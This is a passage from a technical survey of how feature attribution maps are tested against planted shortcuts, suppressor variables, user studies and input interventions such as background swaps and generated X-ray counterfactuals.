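With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a 92% chance of detection, and a feature with no effect never causes a false alarm. These queries are interventions, and they succeed because they directly measure the quantity in question. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that must be changed together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries.

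*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods which satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so agreement among them does not independently confirm an attribution.

Another impossibility result concerns strongly correlated features. If nearly every horse photograph has a tag, training can produce two equally accurate networks, one that depends more on the horse and one that depends more on the tag. No single ranking of the two features can be correct for both networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses a proof checked in the programming language Lean to show that when models differ in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and rank every pair of features. So even if a map shows that one network does not use a shortcut, a retrained copy with the same accuracy may use it.

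### Suppressor variables

So far, an attribution has counted as wrong when it misrepresents what the model does. A map can also be right about the model and still mislead its reader. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied a case with two inputs:

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}.$$

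The task is to recover the signal, which the model $x_1 - x_2$ does perfectly. On its own, $x_2$ is useless because the noise is unrelated to the signal. It is a suppressor variable, meaning that it improves the prediction only by removing noise from another input.

Suppose the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, so $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 3$ and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 4 and $x_2$ a score of −3. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 4, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 3. The scores match the effects of the interventions exactly, and both show that the prediction depends on $x_2$.

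The result changes if the experimenter alters the source of the noise instead of one input:

| Change | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Set $x_2$ to zero and keep $x_1$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Raise the noise itself from 3 to 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The model subtracts $x_2$ to keep the noise from affecting its output, and Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question whether "using a feature" is a good description of this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly warns against reading attributions as causal effects without assumptions about how the data arose.

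Suppressors can have large scores. In a more general version of the example, where the two noises are only partly correlated, the best linear model can give the suppressor more than twice the weight of the informative input. Wilming and colleagues showed that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual form of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score, as do tests that remove or shuffle an input and measure the loss of accuracy. Haufe and colleagues add LRP, citing an earlier proof by other researchers. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had found the same for many methods in simulations, but notes that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate.

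Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output equals the signal, which does not covary with the noise, so $x_2$ scores zero. Unlike most attribution methods, Pattern needs statistics from the data in addition to the model itself.

Whether zero is the better score depends on what people want to know. Haufe and colleagues argue that an important feature should at least have a statistical association with the target, because doctors and engineers will assume that it does. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) therefore treats a suppressor's score as a false positive. But an engineer deciding whether a sensor can fail safely needs to know that the model depends on its reading, $x_2$. If the sensor got stuck at zero, the output would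 go from 1 to 4, and an engineer who had relied on a score of zero would not have expected the change.

The difference affects how people should read maps when looking for Clever Hans predictors. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather could act as suppressors in photographs. A classifier might use the brightness of the sky to correct the colours of an animal, and a map that highlighted the sky would look like evidence of a shortcut. In a hiring model, a large score for sex could mean that the model discriminates, or that it uses sex to remove a bias from another input. Deleting the feature may change the output in both cases, so it does not distinguish between these explanations.

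Checking the data can help distinguish a shortcut from a pure suppressor, because only the shortcut predicts the label by itself. But an association with the label cannot distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate feature, because the tag and the horse's outline both predict "horse".

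## Experiments with planted shortcuts

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know what an attribution map should highlight. They add a feature such as a tag or a particular background to the training pictures so that it predicts the label, train a model on them, and check that the model relies on the feature. Then they compute maps and see whether the feature stands out. Without the check, they might conclude that a map had missed a shortcut when the model had never learned it.

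### Checking that a model uses the shortcut

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When they showed the network these backgrounds without animals, it gave the matching label 97% of the time, so the background alone was enough to produce the answer. They concluded that an ideal attribution map would highlight the whole background and none of the animal.

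Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected that this does not follow. They found that a network trained on the same data could reach high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone, or from both together, so a map that highlighted the dog would not have been wrong. Even a map that covered exactly the background would be ambiguous, because its inner edge traces the dog's outline, and the network could be using that outline to recognise the dog.

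Zhou and colleagues solved the problem by making everything except the shortcut useless. Before adding it, they keep each picture's label with probability $r$ and switch it to the other class otherwise. A model that ignores the shortcut then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the original content of the pictures says nothing about the label, and only the shortcut can lift a model above chance. Luck is not a realistic alternative. On 200 test pictures, the probability of getting at least 190 right by guessing is

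$$\sum_{n=190}^{200}\binom{200}{n}\,2^{-200} \approx 10^{-44}.$$

As a third check, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) adds the shortcut to pictures that a model did not assign to the shortcut's class and measures how often the model switches to that class. The paper calls a model "spurious" if it switches more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switches less than 10% of the time for every class and shortcut tested. A high score shows that the shortcut can produce the answer, but not that the model ignores everything else, so the objection by Zhou and colleagues partly applies here too.

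### How much of the map falls on the shortcut

Zhou and colleagues applied their method to photographs of similar-looking bird species. They trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species with random labels. For each network, they changed the pictures of one class by blurring the outer part, dimming the centre, shifting the colours in a vertical stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or adding a watermark. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so they must have relied almost entirely on the change.

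For these networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the attribution that fell inside the region $R$ where the change could occur:

$$\text{Attr}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The share should be close to 1. A map of random numbers would get the region's share of the picture's area, so a region covering 40% of the picture would receive about 40% of the attribution. SHAP did best of the five methods, with an average of 69% for regions of that size. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse, and no method came consistently close to 1.

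If only one class has watermarks, a network can assign a picture to the other class because it has no watermark, and a faithful map of that prediction would have to highlight the region where a watermark could have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted that region as correct for both classes. Earlier benchmarks often counted only the region altered in the class under study, so they could have rejected a correct map. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME is poorly suited to showing absence because it can grey out a watermark but cannot add a missing one.

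Zhou and colleagues varied how visible each change was, for example by using watermark lettering from 7 to 15 pixels. Only SHAP with watermarks improved consistently as the change became more visible. Even that improvement is of limited use, because people most need a map when they cannot easily see the shortcut.

They also set $r$ above 0.5, so that models could use both the shortcut and the bird. The Shapley value gives a lower limit on how much credit the shortcut should receive. Suppose that $r = 0.7$ and the model is always right. Its accuracy is 0.5 without any information, at most 0.7 with the bird alone, and 1 with the shortcut. The shortcut therefore raises accuracy by 0.5 if it is added first and by at least 0.3 if it is added after the bird, which averages at least 0.4 out of a total gain of 0.5. It should receive at least 80% of the credit in this example, and at least $1.5 -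 r$ of the credit in general.

For watermarks, SHAP's attribution to the shortcut fell as $r$ rose, as it should. Gradients followed the predicted range only in pictures that had the watermark. For the other four changes, even SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values, did not show the trend. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before relying on its maps, by training a model that must use a known feature and checking whether the method highlights it.

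### Features that the model ignores

A useful map must also leave out what the model does not use. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene in every combination, producing 100,000 pictures. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, no better than guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly from 94.0% to 95.5%. For the same picture, the object network's map should therefore give the object much more attribution than the scene network's map does.

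Of the attribution maps, Grad-CAM's showed the largest difference. Yang and Kim also compared the scene network's maps with and without the pasted object, expecting the object to score lower than the scenery it covered. Grad-CAM and plain gradients met this expectation most often. In a third test, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the network's output. In over 80% of pictures, most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients still gave the dog much more attribution than the same area had received without it. Yang and Kim suspect that the cause is the multiplication by the input in methods such as integrated gradients, which had also caused problems in the randomization tests.

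Their design makes the strength of the shortcut adjustable. When dogs appeared in all the bamboo forests and in no other scene, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in every kind of scene, and so didn't help to identify any of them, removing the dog lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM attributed less to the dog as the dog became less useful for identifying the scene. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible in them.

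Plain gradients can also highlight irrelevant features in a different way, which Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) call feature leakage in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Their BlockMNIST pictures have two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains the same meaningless square pattern in every picture. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block changed almost none of their predictions, yet the gradient maps highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

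The gradient had therefore marked every place where a digit could have mattered, including places where this picture had none. The same happens with the score $f = x_1 + x_2$, where one input is 1 or −1 and the other is 0. For the input $(1, 0)$, the gradient is 1 in both positions, although only the first contributed to the score. Shah and colleagues proved a more general version for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the signal can appear in any of the first half of the input's blocks, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large in all of those blocks and zero in the rest. Networks trained on inputs with ten blocks behaved as the theorem predicts. But when networks were trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs, their gradients highlighted only the actual signal.

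Leakage would matter for a copyright tag that moves from corner to corner. A gradient map might then highlight an empty corner, and a person could easily dismiss the map as noise.

### Finding the object that a question asks about

The most favourable results for attribution maps come from a benchmark that has a known relevant object instead of a planted shortcut. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated pictures of 3 to 10 simple shapes on a plain grey surface. Each picture comes with questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The relevant object depends on the question, so a method cannot do well just by outlining everything in the picture.

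Arras and colleagues' network correctly answered 98.2% of 39,761 questions about single objects. For the correct answers, they measured the share of each map's relevance that lay on the right object. LRP averaged 0.85, integrated gradients 0.71, SmoothGrad 0.60, Guided Backpropagation 0.58 and plain gradients 0.49. Grad-CAM, the best of the attribution maps in Yang and Kim's tests, was one of the two worst here. Object size may partly explain this. Yang and Kim's objects were a third to a half the size of the picture, and a coarse map like Grad-CAM's suits objects that large better than it suits a small sphere.

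These scores are close to the best each method can achieve, because Arras and colleagues chose its settings to maximise its score on the benchmark. Integrated gradients reached 0.71 with a baseline of the average colour, but only 0.27 with the usual black one. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 with the settings its inventors recommend, and LRP did very poorly with the ε-rule in every layer. Someone inspecting an ordinary classifier has no answer key with which to choose the settings. The gaps between methods also depended on the objects. When the object covered more than 1,000 pixels, plain gradients rose from 0.49 to 0.82 and LRP only from 0.85 to 0.91. (Samek is one of the inventors of LRP.)

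The best LRP version used the α1β0 rule, which Sixt and colleagues had shown to lose nearly all information from the later layers. The network's design may explain why it still succeeded. The question enters partway through the network and changes the activations above that point, so a map can find the right object by following strong activations, even if it shows little about how the last layers used them. An ordinary image classifier has no question to change its activations, so LRP's success here may not extend to finding shortcuts.

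Arras and colleagues left the pictures unaltered to avoid off-distribution inputs, so they had to assume that the network uses the object each question asks about. They supported this assumption with questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02 on these questions. They also ran a check that counted relevance on any object as correct. LRP and integrated gradients then each placed more than 90% of their relevance correctly, so when they missed the right object, they mostly highlighted another object rather than the empty background.

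### Shortcuts in text

Zhou and colleagues planted a shortcut in beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A classifier reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using these articles. Its attention mechanism gives each word a weight before combining them, and people often read such weights as attributions. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received on average 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs. Anyone who looked for the most heavily weighted words would probably have missed the articles.

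Attribution methods for text do not have a stable ranking either. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts made of words and compared many versions of the four most popular methods. Some versions that earlier work had dismissed were better at finding the shortcut than the versions it had recommended. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) summarise the result as showing that a method's effectiveness depends on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. A developer who doesn't yet know the shortcut therefore cannot look up the right method for it.

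### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

In all these experiments the researchers knew where to look for the shortcut, but in 2022 Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when the person reading the maps does not. They used hand X-rays, from which a model estimates the stage of bone development, knee X-rays, from which it grades arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. As shortcuts, they planted a hospital's tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background, each tied to a single class.

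Let $E_{\text{spu}}$ be the map for a model that relies on the shortcut and $E_{\text{norm}}$ the map for one that does not. Let $x_{\text{spu}}$ be a picture with the shortcut and $x_{\text{norm}}$ one without it, and let $S$ be the structural similarity (SSIM) of two maps. The study used three measures:

- **Known shortcut detection:** $S(E_{\text{spu}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\ \text{mask})$, where the mask highlights only the shortcut. A high value means that the map reveals the shortcut to someone who looks at the right picture.
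- **Cause for concern:** $S(E_{\text{spu}}(x_{\text{norm}}),\ E_{\text{norm}}(x_{\text{norm}}))$. A high value means that, on pictures without the shortcut, the faulty model's maps look like those of a sound one, so nothing would alert the reader.
- **False alarm:** $S(E_{\text{norm}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\ E_{\text{spu}}(x_{\text{spu}}))$. A high value means that the map looks as if the model relies on the shortcut even when it does not. A variant compares $E_{\text{norm}}(x_{\text{spu}})$ with the mask.

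The results for the hand X-rays were as follows, with the mask variant of the false-alarm measure:

| Method | Tag: known shortcut | Tag: false alarm | Tag: cause for concern | Blur: known shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

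All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but their maps resembled the tag's mask to a similar degree when the model ignored it. For dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better when the model did not rely on it (a score of 0.76) than when it did (0.71). Someone who already suspects that the model uses the tag might take either map as confirmation.

The false-alarm figures need some caution because SSIM compares whole pictures, and the mask for a small tag is almost entirely black. A map can therefore score fairly well by being dark in the same places, even if it doesn't highlight the tag. The measure Zhou and colleagues used, the share of attribution inside the region, does not have this problem.

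The cause-for-concern measure is also hard to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but by their own rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean only weak similarity. The maps of the two models differed, except with Guided Backpropagation. To judge the methods, we need to know whether the maps differed more than those of two sound models would, and whether a person without a sound model for comparison could recognise the difference as a sign of trouble. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and takes a more positive view: according to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for the purpose.

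This measure covers only people who never see a picture with the shortcut. An unsuspected shortcut often appears in the pictures people inspect. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC had the source tag, so a random sample of ten would include at least one tagged picture with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Bach and colleagues found that tag without suspecting it beforehand. The reader can still miss a shortcut by looking at the wrong class, since a tag tied to "horse" may leave no trace in a map for "dog". Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise computing maps for pictures that contain the suspected feature and for the class it predicts.

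Blur was much harder to detect than the tag, even for someone who knew about it. A tag occupies one small area that a map can highlight, but blur covers the whole background, so it is hard to recognise on a map, like the fine detail in the product photographs that Kauffmann and colleagues studied. Guided Backpropagation went from the best method for the tag to the worst for blur, which is consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that it mostly reproduces edges. The size of the drop is uncertain because another table in the study gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for the model that relies on blur, on a measure the study does not define.

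The choice of mask also affected the results of the 2020 experiment with birds and dogs, in which Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 methods. Against the mask that highlights the whole background evenly, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, scored 0.075. Against a second mask, weighted by the method's own map of the empty background, every method scored at least 0.78 and VarGrad came first with 0.98. A method can score well against the second mask by being consistent with itself, so a high score is weaker evidence that its map is right about the model.

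### Whether maps help people find shortcuts

A map can highlight a shortcut without changing what anyone decides about the model. The best-known test of this with people had an encouraging result. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed participants ten of its predictions and asked whether they trusted it and what they thought it relied on. Then they showed participants LIME explanations for the same predictions and asked again.

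Before seeing the explanations, more than a third of the participants trusted the classifier and a little less than half mentioned snow. Trust dropped substantially afterwards. But the snow was easy to see, and two of the ten predictions were mistakes, a husky on snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. These two pictures worked like an intervention because they separated the animal from the background. For many participants, the explanation confirmed a suspicion they already had. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without LIME, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the same pictures for longer. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that the sample was small.

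In a more realistic test, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) asked 54 participants, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. One version of the model was trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a blue sky for Chihuahuas. The test pictures had these backgrounds too, so participants would have had little chance of noticing the problem from the predictions alone.

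| Average rating | Normal model | Model trained on planted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People clearly preferred the sound model when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but rated the faulty one slightly higher with integrated gradients. For each method, a majority said that the faulty model's map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended the model. They rejected other faulty models, such as one trained on random labels, more firmly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show how much of the preference for the sound model came from the maps rather than the odd backgrounds.

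Adebayo and colleagues filled this gap in their 2022 study. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and told only some of them that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. A control group saw only the predictions. The others also saw explanations from one of three methods: SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as a tag, that someone defines with example pictures. Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much they affected a prediction.

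| Median rating | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that no group rejected the shortcut model without a warning, and that only the TCAV group did with one. The medians also show a modest benefit from the maps. People with SmoothGrad rated the shortcut model one point below the normal one, with or without a warning, while the control group never rated it lower. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company whose testers were that undecided might well release the model. TCAV did better, but it can only test for a shortcut that someone has already thought of and collected examples of.

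The difference from the husky experiment has several likely causes. Snow was conspicuous and the classifier's mistakes were a clue to it, while the dog-breed models gave few such clues. Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants directly what the classifier was using, which encouraged them to look for a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues instead asked for a decision about the model, and people can notice an odd map and still recommend a classifier whose answers look right. Finally, the 2022 experiment used a control group, so its results exclude any improvement people would have made without an explanation.

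Other shortcuts may never appear in the pictures that people inspect. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this is one reason interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown faults. They planted 12 triggers, or trojans, of three types in networks. Each trigger is a feature that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. They then tested whether tools could help people discover the triggers. A preliminary test of 16 attribution methods showed that the task was difficult. They also evaluated seven feature-synthesis methods, which construct the features that produce a given response from the network and don't depend on a dataset. An attribution map, by contrast, explains one input at a time, so it can expose a trigger only if someone already has an input that contains it.

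## Interventions on the input

Someone who suspects a shortcut can test for it without an attribution map. They add the feature to inputs that lack it, remove it from inputs that have it, or swap it for another, and record how the model's output changes while the object stays the same. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the copyright tag, and DeGrave and colleagues with the markers on X-rays, but their published edits covered only a few pictures. Measuring how much a model relies on a feature in general requires repeating the edit on many pictures and averaging the results.

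### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two versions of one input that differ only in the suspected feature. Let $x_i^{+}$ be the version with the feature and $x_i^{-}$ the version without it, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to the class in question. The average effect over $n$ pairs is

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p(x_i^{+}) - p(x_i^{-})\big].$$

Pairing matters because photographs that happen to have a tag differ from other photographs in many other ways. Both photographs in a matched pair show the same horse in the same field, so these differences cancel.

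The edit itself can damage the picture, so the tester also makes a control edit of the same kind and size elsewhere in the same picture, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches. The tag's effect minus the control's effect is the average of $p(x_i^{c}) - p(x_i^{-})$, where $x_i^{c}$ is the picture with the control edit.

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier gives the following probabilities of "horse" for five tagged photographs:

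| Photograph | Original | Tag painted over | Opposite corner painted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

Painting over the tag lowers the probability by 0.48 on average, and the control edit lowers it by 0.03, so the tag accounts for 0.45. This figure is imprecise because it comes from only five photographs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.74.

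Removing the watermark hardly changed the third photograph's score, perhaps because the horse was clear enough for the classifier to recognize without it. Suppose the score is the larger of two numbers, $w$ for the watermark and $h$ for the horse shape, and both equal 1. Removing either feature leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0, and adding the watermark to an empty meadow raises it from 0 to 1. If removing a feature changes nothing, the remaining cues may have been sufficient, so it is worth also adding the feature, and removing suspected features both singly and together. Testing every combination of $k$ suspected features takes $2^k$ versions of each picture, or 1,024 for ten features.

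*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by editing the visual features that a model cited when explaining its answer. The scoring does not penalize the model for keeping its answer if other valid evidence remains in the edited picture.

### Swapping the background

A background is harder to remove than a tag because something has to take its place. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues replaced backgrounds with real ones from other pictures. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, with 450 test pictures each. They extracted the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. They made the new backgrounds by cutting out the rectangle containing the object in other pictures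 and filling the hole with tiles of the surrounding scenery.

They then pasted each object onto a background from its own class (Mixed-Same) or from a randomly chosen class (Mixed-Rand). Both sets contain the traces of cutting and pasting, so Mixed-Same serves as the control. The difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures how much it matters that the background suits the object. The results for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, were as follows:

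| Accuracy (%) | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |

Of the 19.9 points the first network lost, it lost 13.9 even when the new background came from the right class. Without this control, the whole loss would seem to come from unsuitable backgrounds. Across all the architectures tested, the gap between the two losses was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes.

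The control can change which model looks best. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training vision-language models and reports the smallest losses for its own. Compared with the original pictures, its model lost 17.21 points on Mixed-Rand and 5.95 on Mixed-Same, while a rival, SigLIP, lost 18.09 and 7.03. Subtracting the Mixed-Same loss from the Mixed-Rand loss gives a background gap of 11.26 for LeVLJEPA and 11.06 for SigLIP, which puts SigLIP ahead by a tiny margin.

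An average gap also doesn't show the worst cases. Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading background for each object and found that 87.5% of objects had at least one that made the classifier predict the background's class. One insect background caused this error for 52% of non-insect objects. They also estimate that classifiers needed the background for about 35% of the pictures, meaning that the classifiers were right on the original picture and wrong when the object was on a random background. This estimate has no Mixed-Same control, so some of the 35% must come from the cutting and pasting.

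Classifiers trained on backgrounds alone identified the missing object's class 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The shortcut is therefore available in the data, but only the swaps show that ordinary classifiers use it. Training on Mixed-Rand pictures, where the background no longer predicts the label, made a classifier 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such pictures. Its saliency maps for two example pictures also highlighted more of the object, which is consistent with the intervention's result.

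Researchers still use these pictures. Xiao and colleagues compared average accuracy across whole sets, but *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares pairs of pictures in which the object has the same pixels, position and size. It repeats the comparison with the background blacked out, to check that the result does not depend on one particular replacement background. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) records the probability that each of 72 classifiers assigns to the true class, which reveals changes too small to alter the classifier's answer.

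Newer training methods have not removed models' dependence on the background. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that vision transformers with advanced pretraining, such as DINOv2, had larger background gaps than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own model, which masks parts of the picture before classifying it, had the smallest gap, at 2.4 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) used its own set of 33,000 pictures to test different versions of CLIP and found that largely the same classes depended on the background in each version, although there were exceptions.

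All these swaps treat a background as either suitable or unsuitable. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig varied the mismatch by degrees. They filled in the backgrounds of 1,137 ImageNet pictures after removing the objects, then pasted in objects from 918 classes. To measure how far apart two classes are, they compared the weights $u_i$ and $u_j$ that a trained classifier uses to recognise them,

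$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert},$$

and combined the results from ten classifiers. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models they tested, by 9 to 19 points between the most and least similar pairs. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's position and size and for visible seams at its edge. Some backgrounds, mostly scenes connected with people, had the opposite effect, and objects became easier to recognise as the mismatch grew. An average over all backgrounds partly cancels these opposing effects. The result also depends on how one measures distance, because distances based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of words gave a different curve.

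### Pairs made by image generators

Researchers increasingly use image generators to make matched pairs of images. A generator can produce a picture of how a patient's chest X-ray would have looked if the rays had passed through the body in the other direction, which cutting and pasting cannot do.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used an image generator to test for a shortcut they had planted in the training data. Patients with a severe pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) are often too ill to stand, so technicians take their X-rays from the front instead of from behind. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the direction of the X-ray as a sign of effusion. The researchers built ten training sets that varied the strength of this association, trained a classifier on each, and used the generator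 to reverse the direction in the test X-rays. This changed 11% of predictions for the classifier trained without the association and 47% for the one trained with the strongest. The classifiers' AUC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so AUC alone gave little indication of the problem.

The 11% is a control, because a classifier without the shortcut should not change its answer. The generator may have caused some of those changes. In a separate evaluation of the generator, other classifiers recognised the intended direction in 99.6% of the altered X-rays but the patient's original effusion status in only 72.6%. Those classifiers make mistakes, but the edit may also have changed how the disease looked. The increase from 11% to 47% is therefore better evidence of the shortcut than the 47% alone.

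*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adds a disease to a real X-ray in response to a written prompt. Two radiologists examined 800 edited X-rays, judged 93% realistic, and found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases for six of the eight diseases. They saw no real X-rays for comparison, so the 93% may be too high. Cooke and colleagues then edited normal X-rays and gave them to four existing diagnostic models. Adding one disease raised the models' predictions for all the others, which the researchers interpret as shortcut learning.

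But RoentMod often changed more than the prompt requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the X-rays to which it added fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those to which it added something else. A model that predicts an enlarged heart for one of these X-rays may therefore be right. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger when the model predicts a disease that RoentMod seldom adds by accident, such as a hernia. Two of the models also tended to predict fluid in the lungs whatever the prompt, possibly because they were responding to traces of the editing. X-rays that RoentMod had processed without adding a disease would help to test this.

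Such side effects are a general problem. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) notes that modern image editors are not explicitly trained to leave the rest of the picture unchanged. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) warns that programs that fill in missing regions can add content that looks plausible but is wrong. To catch such errors, *SafetyPairs* (2025) has another model answer specific questions about each picture that an editor has turned from unsafe to safe. People then review the pictures that pass.

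Training on edited pictures can create a new shortcut. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) trained a vision-language model on matched pairs to recognise pictures that violate physical constraints. The model learned to recognise several kinds of violation but lost accuracy under controlled changes. The paper takes the 23.2-point gap as evidence that the model had partly learned to recognise how the pictures were made.

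### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

People can edit text inputs by hand. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect of the visit changed and everything else stayed the same. For example, "excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. Five people labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. The collection contains 15,089 texts, and in 99% of the edits the majority label matched the intended change.

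Because people rated both versions, Abraham and colleagues could measure how much an aspect should matter as well as how much it matters to a model. They trained BERT to predict the overall rating. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
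| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
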